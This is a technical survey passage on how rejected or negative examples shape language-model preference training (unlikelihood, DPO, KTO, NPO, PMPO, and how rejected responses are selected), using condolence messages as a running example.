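A judge of condolence messages could probably reject a wrong name or a line blaming the bereaved with similar reliability. It would have no grounds to reject a merely dull message, and a reward model that penalised dullness would rely on the kind of judgement identified earlier as the least dependable.

The other condition, that the policy already performs well, is easier to satisfy. Current models write acceptable condolence messages most of the time, so probability taken from a bad one is likely to go to an acceptable one. By the arithmetic above, a high success rate also makes penalties the less noisy signal. But moving all the freed probability to a single correct method does no harm in mathematics, whereas it could in writing, where the most likely message may be acceptable precisely because it is conventional. The SynLogic results suggest that penalties alone would teach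 the policy very little about an unfamiliar task, such as writing a poem in a form or dialect it handles badly.

The measure of success would also have to change. Pass@512 is useful to a programmer because tests can identify the one working program among 512. A bereaved reader receives one message, and a developer who wanted to choose the best of 512 would need a reward model, which makes errors among the top-scoring responses. Pass@1 is therefore the closer analogy for most open-ended tasks, and on pass@1 negative-only training only roughly matched GRPO in mathematics and fell well short of it on CodeContests.

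## Training directly on rejected examples

Reinforcement learning penalises responses that the policy has just written. A developer with a file of rejected condolence messages can instead train directly on the file, without sampling new responses. This takes less compute, but the policy may never have been likely to write those messages, so the result depends heavily on what limits how far training lowers their probability.

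### Unlikelihood training

The earliest of these methods dealt with repetition, a simpler fault than tactlessness. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty to the ordinary training loss for every unwanted token c at each position:

−log(1 − p(c))

The unwanted tokens are usually those already in the text, except the correct next token. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) multiplies the penalty by a weight that varies with the task. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) also describes a version in which the model writes a continuation and the loss penalises tokens in any phrase the model repeats. The method needs only text and a rule for picking unwanted tokens, so annotators don't have to reject any examples.

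The penalty lowers the unwanted token's logit by p(c), whereas the plain penalty in the previous section lowers it by 1 − p(c). For "shocked", which had a probability of 0.1, the logit falls by 0.1 instead of 0.9. The reduction is largest for tokens the model favours and shrinks as they become less likely, so it causes little squeezing.

The formula doesn't work for whole messages. If a message has 200 tokens and each has a probability of one half, the probability of the message is about 6 × 10^−61, so the penalty is practically zero however bad the message is. Later losses avoid this by measuring how much more or less likely a response is under the model being trained than under a reference model.

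### One weight in two directions

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. As an earlier section explained, the policy that best balances a reward r against a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how DPO turns this around and reads the reward off the policy:

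r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt

Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the policy, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. If Δ(y) stands for log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), the change in a response's log-probability, the DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(β(Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

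This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Its gradient has two terms, one pushing the chosen response's log-probability up and the other pushing the rejected one's down, and both have the same weight:

β σ(−β(Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)))

With β at 0.1, the weight is 0.05 at the start of training and falls to 0.005 once the gap between the two changes reaches 30. The push weakens as the policy separates the responses, but it never stops if the data has only one vote per pair, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. If the data instead recorded 60 votes for one response and 40 for the other, the pushes would balance at a gap of about 4.

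The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' changes in log-probability from the reference model. One policy could raise the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and lower the rejected one's by 10, while another could lower them by 20 and 40. Both policies have a loss of 0.127, although the second is about 485 million times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response. The KL constraint enters DPO only through the reference probabilities of the two responses in each pair, so the loss does not depend on which other responses gain probability.

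### Labels without pairs

A thumbs-down comes without a second response, so DPO can't use it. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only single responses with the label "good" or "bad". Its name comes from the psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for one response is

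good: λ σ(β(z − Δ(y)))

bad: λ σ(β(Δ(y) − z))

The developer can choose a different weight λ for each label. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, averaged over prompts, according to *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, says that treating the two labels separately makes the method robust when one label is much more common.

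KTO's reference point is a kind of baseline, but it measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, not how good its messages are. KTO therefore treats every message that got a thumbs-down as bad, even if the user's complaint was slight.

DPO's updates are largest on the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO's are largest when Δ(y) equals z and shrink as Δ(y) moves away from z in either direction, so KTO does little to correct a "bad" response that has become much more likely during training. This helps when the response was mislabeled, and *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* describes KTO as resilient to noisy preference data, but it leaves the bad behavior in place when the label was right. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed methods that need pairs, but concluded that no single loss is best in every setting.

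Unpaired responses without labels are even easier to find. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward threshold from a few labelled pairs, then labels other responses as winning or losing depending on whether their rewards are above or below it. With 1 per cent of UltraFeedback's pairs, the method did better than strong baselines with 10 per cent. The theory behind the threshold is less convincing, because for 600 pairs and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the theorem requires the average winning and losing rewards to be about nine standard deviations apart. Using a single threshold also requires scores for different prompts to be comparable, which comparisons within a prompt can't establish.

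### Rejected responses alone

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, wanted to make models forget particular texts. They treated each text as a rejected response with no chosen partner and dropped the chosen response from the DPO loss. The result, NPO, is

(2/β) log(1 + (π(y) / π_ref(y))^β)

The gradient of the NPO loss lowers the log-probability of y with a weight of 2σ(βΔ(y)), the same self-limiting weight that NOPO uses for programs that fail their tests. NPO needs only bad examples. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the loss having a lower bound for any finite β.

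β controls how quickly the penalty weakens as a text becomes less likely. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the loss turns into the plain, unlimited penalty as β approaches zero. The paper uses a β of 0.9, which halves the penalty's weight once a text is 3.4 times less likely than before. With a β of 0.1, the penalty weakens much more slowly.

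The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a rejected response down, relative to the start of training, with β at 0.1 and KTO's z held at 0. For a 300-token message, a fall of 30 in log-probability means each token has become about 10 per cent less likely on average.

| Change in the rejected response's log-probability | Plain penalty | NPO | DPO, chosen response unchanged | DPO, chosen response moves half as far the same way | KTO |
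|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 30 | 1 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Down 10 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Down 30 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Down 50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

NPO and DPO both push a rejected response down less as it becomes less likely. They ease off in the same way as long as the probability of the chosen response stays the same. If that probability falls too, DPO eases off less and keeps pushing down a rejected response that is already very unlikely.

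### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen response, is common in DPO training. Researchers had blamed it on limited model capacity, long responses or training on many examples at once. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that it still occurred when they trained on one prompt at a time with single-token responses, so none of these causes is necessary. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

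| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah" |

In the first row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. In the other rows, the two responses meant nearly the same thing, and training to prefer one made the opposite answer more likely, which they call catastrophic displacement.

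The earlier softmax example doesn't predict this because the logits in that example change independently, so rewarding "sad" and penalising "shocked" left the logit of "sorry" unchanged. A language model computes a vector called the hidden state from the text so far, and each token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's own vector. Changing the hidden state therefore changes many logits at once.

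Suppose that "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0), where the first number stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis. To prefer "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the first vector minus the second, (−0.5, −1), which reduces both emphasis and disagreement. A step of size 1 changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". Starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.838, 0.028 and 0.134. After five steps, "No" has fallen to 0.10 and "Yes" has risen to 0.90, even though each step widened the logit gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss requires.

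Razin and colleagues prove a more general version of this, in which the token vectors change too. They treat the hidden states as if training could adjust them directly, which simplifies a real network. For longer responses, they find that displacement also depends on how similar the hidden states of the two responses are. They measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H is the sum of a response's hidden states over all its positions, the score is

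CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − |H(chosen)|²

A developer can compute this score for a whole dataset before training, with one pass of the model. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer, partly because longer responses add more terms to the sum, so they filtered with a version of the score that corrects for length.

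### Training a model to refuse

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and labeled refusals as preferred over other responses. If both or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. They then trained each model on these pairs with DPO.

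Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar drops on new prompts. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training mostly penalised one refusal and rewarded another. Choosing the winner of these pairs at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the drop.

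Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the damage and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. The filter tended to remove pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was. It is wasteful, since it discards at least 85 per cent of the data, although the models had generated the data themselves.

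Two competent condolence messages are similar in the same broad way as two refusals. But lowering the probability of a refusal can lead a model to comply, whereas a good condolence message that loses probability may simply be replaced by another good one. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. They also say it is hard to describe which responses gain probability in such settings, so the risk for creative writing remains unmeasured.

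### Keeping the chosen response likely

A common remedy adds an ordinary likelihood term for the chosen response to the DPO loss, so that training keeps raising that response's likelihood even after the gap has become wide. In the refusal experiment, this also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering raised them more. In open-ended tasks, however, the extra term makes the policy imitate the chosen message even if it was only less clumsy than the rejected one.

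Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter remedy, DPO-PG, in *Differential Information*. DPO-PG raises the probability of the chosen response without raising that of the rejected one. It does this with a projected gradient, which removes the part of an update that would break this constraint. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on two sets of instructions and evaluated it on Arena-Hard, which measures win rates on difficult prompts, and WildBench, which gives an Elo rating like those used in chess.

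| Training | Arena-Hard, Magpie-Pro data (%) | WildBench, Magpie-Pro data | Arena-Hard, Magpie-G27 data (%) | WildBench, Magpie-G27 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, range over four values of β | 18.5 to 23.4 | 1141.7 to 1146.9 | 25.4 to 30.0 | 1136.9 to 1148.7 |
| DPO-PG | 19.6 | 1130.1 | 24.0 | 1130.1 |

Preventing displacement made the model worse at following general instructions in nearly every comparison. The model did better than DPO on a group of question-answering tests, where there is a correct answer to make more likely. Won and colleagues argue that displacement is a side effect of smoothing. Chosen responses are often among the most likely under the reference model, so a policy that learns to spread its probability over more responses has to make the chosen ones less likely.

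Their evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the result. They estimate how spread out the learned preference is and link a wider spread to better instruction following. Yet with the Magpie-G27 data, the DPO run with by far the widest spread had the lowest scores of the four DPO runs on both tests. The estimates were also unstable enough that they marked one as a possible outlier. Still, the comparison gives developers a reason not to treat a fall in the chosen response's probability as a fault in itself. An annotator who picks one of two condolence messages hasn't said that the policy should write it more often than every other good one.

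### Removing bad responses from the reference model

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, give the freed probability an explicit destination. Their method, PMPO, takes responses from a reference model, each with the label "good" or "bad", in any proportion. It builds on expectation-maximization, which alternates between finding a better target distribution and fitting the policy to it. The target multiplies the reference probability of each response by the probability that it is good:

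target(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × P(good | y)

Fitting the policy to this target means raising the likelihood of the good responses, and the bad ones play no part. To bring them in, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace P(good | y) with 1 − P(bad | y). The 1 tells the policy to fit everything that the reference model writes, and the subtraction takes the bad responses out again. Fitting everything the reference model writes is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so the KL term comes out of the derivation. The combined objective is

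α × (average log π of good responses) − (1 − α) × (average log π of bad responses) − β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

At α = 1, training uses only good responses, which already provide a target, so it needs no KL term. At α = 0, training uses only bad responses and does need the KL term, because without it the objective could grow without limit as the probability of those responses fell. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that their experiments agree with both predictions.

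The earlier example, with "sorry" at 0.6, "sad" at 0.3 and "shocked" at 0.1, shows what the KL term does. Five plain penalties on "shocked" nearly eliminated "sad" as well. With α = 0 and β = 10, the best solution for PMPO reduces "shocked" to 0 and keeps the other two words in proportion, at 0.667 and 0.333. With β = 20, "shocked" keeps a probability of 0.053. With β below 10, the penalty outweighs the KL term's pull on "shocked", and the log-probability of "shocked" has no lower limit.

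The right β is 1 divided by the share of bad responses, so it differs between prompts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one value for all prompts, as a simplification. If that value is 10 and half the reference model's responses to a prompt are bad, the optimal model would still give bad responses to that prompt 44 per cent of the time. A value of 2 would suit that prompt but be too small for the example above.

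This direction of the KL divergence also suits writing tasks, because it becomes large when the policy stops writing something that the reference model writes. It therefore protects both unusual and dull messages, as long as nobody has labelled them bad. The derivation assumes that the examples came from the reference model, so it doesn't cover rejected messages by other writers.

### Do penalties shape the final responses?

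These formulas don't show what the penalties contribute over a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for measuring this, called endpoint probing, in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (since retitled *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*). They train a model to the end and record its responses to a set of prompts. Then, at each of several checkpoints saved during training, they compute one gradient for making those final responses more likely and another for the training loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, an update at that checkpoint moves the model towards its final responses.

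Because gradients add up, the score splits exactly into one part for the rewarded examples and another for the penalised ones. It is a first-order estimate, so it is most reliable for small steps, and it does not measure the quality of the final responses. The table shows the results for prompts outside the training data.

| Method | Task | Rewarded examples push the model | Penalised examples push the model |
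|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Forgetting 200 examples | (none used) | Towards its final responses |
| DPO | Conversation | Towards, later away | Away, later towards |
| PPO | Conversation | Towards | Away |
| GRPO | Calling software functions, retail customer service, mathematics | Towards | Away |

NPO trains only on rejected examples, so its positive score is unsurprising. The gradients became less aligned as training went on, which may be an early sign of the instability other work has found in negative-only training.

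In DPO, the rewards at first pushed the model toward its final responses and the penalties pushed it away from them, but these roles later reversed. For Qwen3-1.7B, the reversal happened between steps 120 and 150. In separate tests, Wang and colleagues removed the penalties early in training and the rewards later on. Both changes lowered win rates, even though each removed the part that was pushing away from the final responses. They conclude that this part restrains the other. On new prompts from the training dataset itself, the rewarded examples had most of the influence on the model's responses.

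The penalties in PPO and GRPO never dominated in this way. With PPO, the two parts nearly cancelled, leaving the overall score slightly below zero. With GRPO, the score fluctuated around zero in function calling but stayed positive in mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties keep the policy exploring alternatives. A simpler possibility is that both methods penalise the policy for its own recent responses, which share many words and patterns with its final ones. Penalising the recent responses would therefore tend to make the final ones less likely, whether or not it led to anything new.

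However, sampling from the policy does not produce the pattern by itself. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on fresh pairs from the current policy, the two parts still swapped roles. In distillation, where a stronger model scores each token the student generates, the penalties pushed the student towards the final responses throughout training.

### Changing the weight of penalties during training

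Wang and colleagues used these findings to vary the weight of the penalties. Their version of DPO begins with rewards alone, at double weight, and gradually shifts to penalties alone. For PPO and GRPO, they kept the weight of the rewards fixed and changed only that of the penalties, on a schedule chosen using validation data. The adjusted methods had higher average scores over three runs than the originals in every setting.

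The gains for DPO were large. Qwen3-1.7B won 72.1 per cent of comparisons with its earlier supervised version after ordinary DPO, and between 83.6 and 87.9 per cent under several alternative schedules. Llama3-8B won 67.1 per cent after ordinary DPO and between 69.5 and 77.5 per cent under the alternatives. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and GPT-5.5 judged the responses. The win rates are not corrected for length, so longer responses may explain some of the gain.

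The schedule is also hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which removing the penalties at the start did harm, because it removes them for the first 2,500 steps with Pythia-2.8B and the first 100 with Qwen. The earlier test measured win rates during that early phase, so the later penalties may make up for that harm. The late phase stops rewarding the chosen response altogether, which is the opposite of adding a likelihood term. Its success on general instructions is consistent with Won and colleagues' view that the chosen response need not stay likely.

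The evidence for adjusting PPO and GRPO is less clear. For Llama3-8B with PPO, the chosen schedule repeatedly cut the penalties to about a twentieth of their normal weight. With GRPO, the weight stayed at nine-tenths in mathematics and rose in the retail task as more groups of responses succeeded completely. But in function calling, which had only 58 updates, the weight was 0.999 in four steps out of ten and 1 in the rest. Such a small change is unlikely to have improved the model, so the gain on that task probably came from chance or the selection of checkpoints.

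## Choosing which bad responses to train on

DPO trains on whatever rejected responses the developer supplies. For a condolence message, the rejected response could be the policy's own weakest attempt, one from a smaller model, a good message that someone deliberately made worse, or a real message that readers disliked.

### What the contrast teaches

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data and training. If π_w(y) is the probability of response y among the chosen responses and π_l(y) its probability among the rejected ones, that policy is

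π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β)

The derivation treats the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt as independent draws, and what DPO learns depends only on the ratio of a response's probability in the chosen group to its probability in the rejected group. If a third of the messages in both groups contain the line "time heals all wounds", and the groups are otherwise alike, DPO leaves the line's frequency unchanged, even if readers dislike it.

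Accidental differences between chosen and rejected messages affect training as much as intended ones. Suppose 60 per cent of the chosen messages and 40 per cent of the rejected ones are longer than 100 words, and the two sets don't otherwise differ. With β at 0.1, a policy that wrote long messages half the time would end up writing them 99.97 per cent of the time. Real training stops far short of this, but it shifts the policy in the same direction.

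### Where the rejected responses come from

When both responses are sampled from the policy, they share its vocabulary and formatting habits, so they have few accidental differences apart from those the scorer happens to favour. Training on these pairs teaches the policy to favour its better responses, but can't remove a fault that appears in every sample. A common alternative is to improve the chosen response. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a reward model for empathetic dialogue, pairs polished rewrites with lower-scoring responses from an earlier stage. If one model does all the rewriting, its style also distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

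Weaker models can generate rejected responses with less compute, and in programming these responses can be more useful than the policy's own. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on pairs of programs. The chosen program came from GPT-4o and passed its tests, while the rejected program failed at least one. At every size, models trained on failures from a smaller model did better than those trained on failures from a model of their own size. For the 14-billion-parameter model, switching entirely to failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the average success rate from 59.7 to 63.3 per cent.

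Their explanation is that a strong model's failures are often near misses. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest gets the main feature wrong. A program that returns the largest number, but returns zero when every number is negative, gets that feature right, so pairing it with the correct answer offers less useful contrast. Part of the gain did not depend on the specific errors. Rejected programs still worked better than gibberish of the same length when Cai and colleagues attached them to the wrong prompts, even when they also shuffled the tokens.

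When a small model writes the rejected condolence message, no test confirms that the message is worse than the chosen one. The two models also differ in style, so the policy can reduce the DPO loss by learning which model wrote each message. Cai and colleagues cite earlier safety research in which policies trained on pairs from several models learned superficial shortcuts of this kind.

Deliberately damaging a good response gives the developer more control over how the two responses differ. To train a reward model that judges stories, Xia, Peng and colleagues (*StoryAlign*, 2026) had a language model rewrite human stories under narrow instructions, such as to change only the ending. This produced about 30,000 pairs. When they had paired human stories directly with model-written ones, training converged quickly and the reward model performed poorly. They attribute this to the large quality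 gap and surface differences. For another 10,000 pairs, language models wrote both stories, but one model was given the human author's continuation. They checked each method's assumption about which story is better on only 20 samples.

Damaged responses can also be designed so that a model can't reject them by a particular cue, such as having few words in common with the prompt. *DRE* (2025), a paper on evaluating dialogue, uses irrelevant replies that repeat words from the conversation. A condolence message of this kind might mention the grandmother and her roses, then give advice on pruning.

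Bad responses written by people include faults that nobody would think to request, but they are hard to identify. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026), a study of mental-health support, first tried using downvoted Reddit comments as the basis for rejected responses. The votes often reflected engagement rather than relevance, so the study had GPT-4.1 write bad replies instead, following 11 harmful strategies such as emotional invalidation and misguided positivity. The chosen responses summarised the support in the comments. A summary of several comments may make more points than a single bad reply, which could be another accidental cue for telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

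*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compares human and synthetic negatives on Amazon book reviews. Most methods performed about as well when the negatives were written by a language model as when they were real reviews by other users. However, the tests measure word overlap with a reference review, so a policy could score higher by learning to sound less like a language model, without learning more about the user's taste.

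A rejected response can also come from a strong model. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected replies from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 to the same points in emotional-support conversations, and three annotators voted on each pair. The chosen replies averaged 76 words and the rejected ones 70, so length is only a weak cue to which reply was chosen. These pairs come closer to contrasting a good reply with a better one, but a two-to-one vote on such a pair may reflect little more than chance.

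### Two standard deviations below the mean

Developers who score many samples for one prompt usually use the highest-scoring response as the good example and the lowest-scoring as the bad one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the results of this method don't reliably improve with more samples and can get worse. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts from UltraFeedback and scores from the reward model ArmoRM.

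They sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. From these they picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. The seven can be paired in 21 ways, and each pairing gave one dataset, with the higher-scoring response as the chosen one. They trained each of the four models on each dataset, which produced 84 policies. The main measure was the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

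The best pair was usually a chosen response at μ + 2σ and a rejected one at μ − 2σ. If the scores of the condolence messages have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, this means choosing a message that scores about 2.3 and rejecting one that scores about 0.7. The table shows win rates, in per cent, from a repeat with 400 samples per prompt on the instruction-tuned Llama model.

| Rejected response | Highest score chosen | μ + 2σ chosen |
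|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | |

The evidence that both extremes do harm is stronger than the evidence for an exact optimum. In the first column, moving the rejected response from μ − 2σ up to the mean lowers the win rate by 0.9 points, while moving it down to the lowest score lowers it by 7.1. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so the sampling error of a plain win rate near 50 per cent is about 1.8 points.

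Xiao and colleagues also propose a simpler recipe, in which the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five random samples and the chosen response is the highest-scoring of all the samples. Results generally improved as the total number of samples grew from 5 to 200. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but if scores are normally distributed, it is on average only 1.16σ below the mean. The next table shows where the lowest score would fall in larger samples, along with the Llama model's win rates when the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest.

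| Samples per prompt | Expected lowest score | In the condolence example | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | μ − 1.16σ | 1.03 | 45.2 |
| 20 | μ − 1.87σ | 0.75 | 46.9 |
| 60 | μ − 2.32σ | 0.57 | 43.0 |
| 200 | μ − 2.75σ | 0.40 | 43.1 |
| 400 | μ − 2.97σ | 0.31 | 42.0 |

If scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 60 samples would be only about a third of a standard deviation below the recommended μ − 2σ. Yet using it as the rejected response gave a win rate five points below the 48.1 per cent reached with a rejected response near μ − 2σ and the highest of 200 samples as the chosen one. Such a small difference in score seems unlikely to explain the lower win rate. The real scores may have a long lower tail, where garbled or misjudged responses score far below the rest.

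In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which suggests overfitting. If the rejected message is garbled, the policy can learn to distinguish it from the chosen one without learning what makes a condolence message kind. Penalising a very unlikely message can also cause the squeezing described earlier. Xiao and colleagues argue that large samples widen the score gap until the DPO loss saturates and provides little signal, but the loss uses the policy's own log-probability ratios, which start at zero whatever scores the reward model gave.

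### When the lowest score is a mistake

Selecting responses with extreme scores also selects the reward model's largest mistakes. The model might wrongly give a score of 0 to one good condolence message in every 100, perhaps because the message includes a dark joke that the family would love. If the other scores follow the normal distribution from the example, the lowest-scoring of five samples is one of these good messages about 5 per cent of the time, but with 200 samples this rises to about 87 per cent. Using the message with the score closest to 0.7 as the rejected response nearly always avoids these mistakes.

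Only rare, large scoring errors make the very lowest score untrustworthy. With small, ordinary errors, a lower score still means a worse message on average. For example, if each score is the true quality (standard deviation 0.32) plus an independent error (standard deviation 0.24), the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. The true quality of a message scoring 0.7 then averages 0.51 below the mean, and that of a message scoring 0.4 averages 0.70 below.

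The highest-scoring response carries the same risk, since it may be the most overrated. For the Llama model, however, choosing the highest-scoring response gave similar results to choosing the one at μ + 2σ when the rejected response was at μ − 2σ. Xiao and colleagues' experiments don't show how much of the harm from rejecting the lowest-scoring response came from misjudged responses rather than garbled ones.

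For stories, both kinds of selection would be much less reliable. Xia and colleagues tested how often reward models could pick the best of four stories. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time, ArmoRM succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model that Pan and colleagues used succeeded 32.7 per cent of the time. The labels for which story was best came largely from votes by language models, which people then checked, so they are an imperfect record of human taste.

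*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one in a noticeable share of the pairs in open DPO datasets, across most types of task. Filtering out these pairs removes some labelling errors, but also any human preferences that the reward model failed to learn.

### Does the rejected response matter much?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than that of the rejected one. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Each prompt had five responses from a mix of sources, and the Skywork model ranked them from best to worst. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in per cent, after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model scored 12.7.

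| Grade of the response that varies | Rejected response varies, best chosen | Chosen response varies, worst rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5 | |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Best | | 36.5 |

Changing the rejected response moved the result by 2.9 points, and changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the ranges were 1.7 points for the rejected response and 5.7 for the chosen one.

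Pairs with a wider gap usually also have a better chosen response, so Pan and colleagues also tried to separate the two effects. With the chosen responses fixed, widening the average score gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another dataset raised the win rate by 0.8 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Pan and colleagues also attribute gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points to wider gaps, but the chosen responses in those comparisons also differ in quality.

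Much of the improvement seems to come from imitation. Supervised training on only the best responses reached 35.8 per cent, close to DPO's 36.5 per cent. Pan and colleagues prove that for small β, DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected ones sampled from the current policy is approximately supervised training with a weak KL penalty. This follows from the earlier result that equal penalties on everything the policy writes cancel out on average. The approximation doesn't apply when a developer rejects only the low-scoring samples.

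Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also stress good responses, because DPO gets no direct signal about responses missing from the data. The two papers share two authors, so this is not independent support. Kim and colleagues found that responses similar in meaning to the chosen one became more likely after a single update, so training can make a good response more likely even if it isn't in the dataset.

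One of Pan and colleagues' results complicates their conclusion. When they mixed in 10 per cent of data whose rejected responses came from the policy itself, while keeping the average quality of the chosen responses the same, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent. That was a larger change than any they got by varying the grade of the rejected response. The source of a rejected response may therefore matter even when its grade matters little.

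The conflict with Xiao and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. If the five scores behave like draws from a normal distribution, the average scores of the four grades of rejected response range from μ − 1.16σ to μ + 0.5σ. Xiao and colleagues' results are also fairly flat across most of that range when the highest-scoring response is chosen. Their large losses occurred when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring of a large sample or was close to the chosen one, and Pan and colleagues' grades probably include few examples of either.

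### Moderately bad solutions and the ideal mixture

In mathematics, *TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) also found that moderately bad responses worked best. The researchers built preference trees, in which several solutions branch off from the steps of a correct one, and ChatGPT scored each solution from −100 to 100. They used DPO to train Qwen2-7B-Instruct with four groups of incorrect solutions, whose average scores were 7, 56, 75 and 86. On two sets of word problems, rejected solutions with moderate scores worked better than those with the lowest or highest. Liao and colleagues argue that very bad solutions differ too much from correct ones to be informative, while nearly correct ones differ too little.

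The groups overlapped in quality. Scores in the lowest group had a standard deviation of 68, so it included both very bad solutions and good ones. The average of 86 out of 100 for incorrect solutions also suggests that ChatGPT marked generously or that some of them were correct. Liao and colleagues' own method, which trains on the whole ranked list, beat DPO with any of the four groups and improved as the list grew. Using more of the bad responses may therefore help more than finding the best one to train on.

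Won and colleagues ask what the whole collection of rejected responses should look like. Some researchers want the strongest possible contrast with the chosen response, and others want only fine distinctions. If the chosen responses come from the reference model and π* is the policy the developer wants, the ideal distribution of rejected responses is

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_ref(y) / π*(y))^β
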